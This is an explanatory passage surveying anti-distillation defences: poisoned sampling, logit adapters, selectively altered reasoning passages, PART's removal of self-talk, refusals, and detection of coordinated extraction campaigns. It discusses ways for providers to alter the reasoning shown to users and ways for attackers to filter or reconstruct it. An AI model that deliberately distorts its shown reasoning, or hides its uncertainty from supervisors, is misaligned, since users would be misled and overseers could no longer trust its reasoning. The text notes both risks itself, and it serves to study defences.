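Customers need readable reasoning, and attackers can discard text that is obviously damaged. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports that antidistillation sampling sometimes made a teacher switch languages partway through its reasoning on English questions. The paper calls this "anti-distillation hacking". The teacher still reaches the correct answer, so its accuracy doesn't reflect how hard its reasoning is to follow.

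A provider that measured only accuracy would miss this harm, so the paper proposes also judging a defence by how fluent and useful the reasoning is. Its own method adjusts the teacher's logits in a way meant to keep the text fluent.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) treats the problem as a game between a defender who alters reasoning and an attacker who looks for signs of alteration. Its method changes only a few passages that strongly influence what a student model learns, and is meant to keep the whole text coherent. Suppose a provider alters 10,000 solutions and an attacker recognises 90% of them. The attacker discards those and trains on the remaining 1,000, together with any clean text. A weaker alteration that the attacker recognises in only 10% of solutions could do more harm to the student, because 9,000 altered solutions would remain.

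However, concentrating the changes in a few places may mislead people who rely on the reasoning, because a passage that strongly influences a student model is probably also important to the argument. If the provider deletes the passage instead, an attacker could use a model to try to reconstruct it, as with summaries.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* describes two other approaches from 2026. One instructs a model to write reasoning that is less useful for distillation, and the other changes tokens after the model has written them, choosing the changes that most increase a proxy student's loss. The second has the same weakness as antidistillation sampling, because the attacker's student may differ from the proxy.

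### Removing self-talk

*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) presents PART, a method that rewrites reasoning without trying to introduce errors. It targets self-talk, such as "hmm" or "wait, let me check that", which adds little to the argument but is hard for student models to predict.

A token to which the student gives a probability of 0.01 contributes about 44 times as much to the distillation loss as one to which it gives 0.9. A few unexpected remarks can therefore have a large effect on training, even when the calculations around them are easy to predict. Self-talk may also teach a student when to stop and check its work.

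The paper reports that the rewritten text hinders distillation but still contains the original information, according to human judges and measures of word overlap and meaning. This is better for customers than text with deliberate mistakes. But someone supervising an agent may want to see the hesitation that PART removes, because it can show where the agent was unsure.

PART also leaves the reasoning open to reconstruction because it keeps the information. If a weak model can expand a short summary into useful reasoning, it should be able to add self-talk to a complete solution. Javaheri and colleagues did not test PART, but they argue that an attacker can rebuild a close enough version of the reasoning from any processed text that preserves its meaning.

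### What each defence expects of the attacker

| Defence | What the provider changes | Attacker it is suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Leaves out most of the reasoning | Trains on the summaries without expanding them |
| Antidistillation sampling | Chooses tokens that harm a proxy student | Trains on the text as it is and does no further training |
| Conflict-aware logit adapters | Adjusts the logits while trying to keep the text fluent | Trains on fluent text without rewriting it |
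| *Hiding in Plain Sight* | Alters a few influential passages | Looks for damaged text but misses the altered passages |
| PART | Removes self-talk and keeps the information | Trains on the rewritten text without restoring the self-talk |

None of these assumptions is safe against a well-funded competitor. Expanding or rewriting text with a small model costs little compared with reinforcement learning, and both are ordinary parts of preparing training data. Javaheri and colleagues also point out that rephrasing often destroys subtle patterns in text, as researchers found with watermarks, hidden patterns meant to show that a model wrote the text.

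As with DOGe, the attacker can also keep only reasoning that leads to a correct answer. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer. A defence that works by introducing mistakes then has to leave the answer correct and make the surrounding steps convincing but harmful to a model trained on them, which greatly limits the changes it can make.

Removing information would be more effective than disguising it, but honest users need that information. A mathematician who asks for a proof and a competitor who wants to train a model to write proofs may send the same request. If the provider leaves out several steps, the response is less useful to both.

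Refusing a narrow class of requests can be a better trade-off. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that block answers to cybersecurity questions, and Javaheri and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that says these safeguards stopped a rival from using the model to improve its own cyber abilities. Honest security researchers also lose access to these answers, but other customers hardly notice.

Providers can also look at many requests together. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. One such request looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data.

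日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's revised usage policies, in force since 20 November 2026, forbid customers to use its models to create training data or tasks, grade answers or select data for a competing model. The ban also applies to people who do this on someone else's behalf. A contractual rule like this can cover an attacker who never asks for the model's reasoning, but OpenAI still has to recognise what the attacker is doing to enforce it.

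Javaheri and colleagues believe that existing detection mostly finds campaigns after the damage is done. Anthropic, however, caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. To prevent such copying, a provider would have to connect related requests across accounts and locations before the attacker has enough answers to make further training worthwhile.
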